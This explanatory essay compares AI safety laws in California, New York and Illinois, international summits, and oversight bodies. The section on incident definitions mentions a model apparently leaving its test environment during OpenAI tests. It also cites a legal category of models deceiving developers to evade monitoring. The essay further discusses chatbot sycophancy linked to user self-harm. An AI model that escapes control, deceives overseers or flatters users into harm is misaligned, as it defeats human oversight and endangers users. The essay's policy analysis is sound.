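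Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the prohibition, instead requiring large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone may be about to die (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

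### New York and Illinois

New York made a similar change within a few months. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, which required developers to test for an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm before releasing a model. In March 2026, an amendment Hochul had negotiated replaced the whole text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

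The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This is useful because a rule that applies only at release would miss models that do damage while the developer is still testing them.

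Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* quotes the bill's sponsor as wanting safeguards "in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs". The law's main innovation is a yearly independent audit. It takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

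| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | California | California | New York | Illinois |
| In force from | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, partly 2028 |
| Harm it targets | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Over 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Heaviest duties fall on | Developers of models above the cost threshold | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
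| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The figures for the Illinois penalties come from a fact sheet by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.002% of revenue, whereas the EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion.

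Legislators in California and New York first tried to prevent dangerous releases, but ended up requiring information about them instead. This is understandable when the size of the danger is so uncertain, since publishing assessments costs little and makes a government more likely to receive a usable warning. But information helps only if someone can act on it in time, and none of the three enacted laws gives officials a clear power to stop a release because they find the risk too high.

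The laws also rely heavily on each developer's own promises. New York can penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a vague promise carries less legal risk than a precise one. Illinois's audits only partly solve this. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), auditors will examine whether the developer complies with the law and whether its internal controls work. A developer with weak safeguards could pass if it had described them accurately.

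New York's computation threshold may exclude capable models. Based on the reported training figures, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models would fall outside the state's definition of a frontier model, although some are more capable than larger models from a year or two earlier.

### What counts as an incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of these definitions. New York's law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

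- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The break-in is not known to have killed or hurt anyone, and no report puts the damage near $1 billion. Only the last definition might fit. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, so lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI's tests were of that type, whether leaving the test environment amounted to deceiving the company, and how much the event raised the risk of catastrophe. California's law, already in force in July, uses nearly the same wording. It is therefore unclear whether a developer had to report the year's best-known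 warning sign.

New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer decides that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to have good reason to believe that one has. The state may therefore hear about an incident more than three days after it happens. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own tests until days after Hugging Face had contained it.

These definitions also leave out accumulative risk, because the 50 deaths or injuries must come from one incident. Suppose a faulty update made a chatbot so agreeable that 100 users injured themselves after 100 separate conversations. The total would be twice the legal threshold, but each incident would involve only one injury. Flattery also isn't among the behaviours the laws list, which are help with weapons, serious crimes without human oversight, and escape from control.

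### A law about single conversations

California has a separate law for harms of that kind. SB 243, which Newsom signed two weeks after SB 53, covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. This probably includes some general assistants. The law applies regardless of training cost or company size.

SB 243 requires operators to have a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing material about suicide or self-harm. The procedure must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that they are not talking to a person. From July 2027, operators must also report their crisis referrals to the state every year.

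SB 243 and SB 53 differ most in who can enforce them. Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and New York and Illinois likewise give private citizens no right to sue under their frontier laws. The difference comes partly from the harm each law addresses, since injured users have an obvious reason to sue. But a private right to sue might have helped with later dangers too, for example by letting employees seek a court order when their company ignored its own framework.

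Present harm does not guarantee a strict law. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots could not foreseeably encourage harm such as suicide. He thought the bill might end up banning children from using the chatbots altogether. He had also rejected a prohibition when he vetoed SB 1047, but this time children had already died.

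The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed a law in October that will restrict emotionally manipulative and sycophantic AI responses to minors from June 2027, five months after the RAISE Act takes effect. In 2027 the same companies will therefore have to meet one set of rules on catastrophes and another on conversations with minors. There is no sign that either law prevented the other.

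### Summits and institutes

The names of international AI summits changed faster than legislation did. The 2023 meeting at Bletchley was called the AI Safety Summit. The 2024 meeting in Seoul dropped "Safety" from its name, becoming the AI Seoul Summit, and added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. France hosted the AI Action Summit in 2025, with sessions on work, culture and AI in the public interest. India held the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026 under the motto "People, Planet, Progress", and one of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI.

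The summits' agendas changed, but the practical results of the early ones mostly survived. Bletchley led to the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio chairs, which has continued through every change in the summits' name. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. New York's RAISE Act made such frameworks compulsory after the summits had moved on to other subjects. Its opening findings mention that the major developers already publish them voluntarily.

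The new agendas also did less for people suffering present harms than critics of Bletchley might have hoped. The Paris summit produced a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. It created no rights for people harmed by unfair algorithmic decisions. Its clearest result was a $400 million pledge from governments, foundations and companies to Current AI, a new body that funds AI in the public interest.

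Three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would set up a team with the interior ministry to study crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The change therefore shifted attention from one present harm, discrimination, to others, rather than simply favouring future risks over present ones. The institute has also continued to study loss of control over AI. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, and in December 2026 it reported on how AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

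The institute has never had the power to make a company hand over a model, and the renaming did not change that. It grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of public money, so it can hire good researchers, but it depends on companies' cooperation. Anthropic's decision not to share Claude Mythos 5.1 with it in 2026 limited its work more than the word "security" in its name did.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and impose fines. But a report by Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. New York will fund its oversight office more securely, by charging the cost to the large developers it oversees. Staff numbers, budgets and legal powers are better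 evidence than an office's name of whether a government has changed its priorities.

### Rules for every stage of a system's life

Most of these measures apply mainly to one kind of harm or at one stage. In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) instead call for oversight at every major stage, from design and training to release and later fine-tuning. The essay draws on their law review article, *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, where they argue for regulating the technology itself as well as its particular applications. They think such rules would serve both people worried about present harms and those worried about later dangers.

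They give two main reasons. Legislators can amend an existing law on present harms to meet new threats, which is easier than writing a new one. Fear of catastrophe can also win support for regulation among people who don't usually worry about discrimination or privacy.

The AI Act has now tested the first reason. European lawmakers responded to Grok's deepfakes with a ban that took effect in less than a year, because they could add a few paragraphs to an existing law. This supports Tokson and colleagues. But the same amendment postponed the high-risk rules, so lawmakers can also easily weaken a law that is easy to extend.

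The evidence for the second reason is less encouraging. Fear of catastrophe helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois, but those laws contain nothing about biased hiring or lending. Their supporters won votes by keeping them narrow. The laws could still help later if the offices that enforce them gain expertise and legislatures give those offices more work. So far, legislatures have passed separate laws for the two kinds of harm more often than laws that cover both.

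The proposal is strongest on changes made after release. A law that checked models only before release would have missed the weakening of OpenAI's self-harm guidelines that the Raine family's lawyers date to February 2025, months after the model's launch. New York requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model, but the report only has to cover catastrophic risk, so it can omit a change in how a chatbot responds to a suicidal user. A rule for later changes that covered both kinds of harm would fill this gap.

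Tokson and colleagues give red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, as an example of a shared measure. They say it can reveal abusive output as well as dangerous knowledge and a tendency to be manipulated. The same team could look for all of these, but, as with audits, a legislature would still have to specify which tests it wanted.

#### Cost and vagueness

Oversight at every stage would be expensive, and the EU has struggled to introduce even its present rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus gave more time without fixing this. Soares's critics fear that too many systems will escape the rules, while Raposo thinks the rules themselves are the problem. Both could be right, because a company that finds the requirements excessive has more reason to sell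 its product before they apply.

Exempting small companies reduces the cost of regulation, but this works much better for laws on catastrophic risk than for laws on present harms. Only a rich company can currently train a frontier model, so a revenue threshold of $500 million exempts few developers of dangerous models. But a firm with ten employees can sell hiring software that discriminates against thousands of people.

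Vagueness is a problem for laws on both kinds of harm. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act prohibited "unreasonable" risks or required tests for them, without saying how much risk was unreasonable. The AI Act treats some AI in ordinary products as high-risk if it is a "safety component", but the European Union admitted in the omnibus that the original definition was too unclear for makers to tell whether their systems qualified. The new definition excludes features that serve only convenience or efficiency. The later American laws use numbers, such as 50 people and $1 billion, to specify how bad an outcome must be, but not how likely. A "foreseeable and material" risk of that outcome could still mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

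#### When one aim works against another

Some measures help with one aim at the expense of another, and covering more stages does not remove the conflict. Tokson and colleagues suggest that laws on immediate harms might deter developers from publishing their models' weights, which they consider an advantage because open models are hard to regulate. Withholding the weights would also make it harder for outside researchers to examine models for bias. SB 243 has a similar difficulty, since an operator can respond to signs of suicidal thinking only if its software scans private conversations for them.

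The omnibus contains the clearest example. To check whether a program treats people differently by ethnicity or disability, a company may need to know these details about the people in its data, but privacy law protects such information most strictly. The original Act allowed these checks in only a few cases. The omnibus extends the permission to other AI systems and to the companies that use them, and Caroli reports that civil society groups opposed this as a threat to fundamental rights. Lawmakers accepted some loss of privacy for the sake of fairness but set conditions. A company may use the sensitive data only if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. It may not pass the data on, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias.
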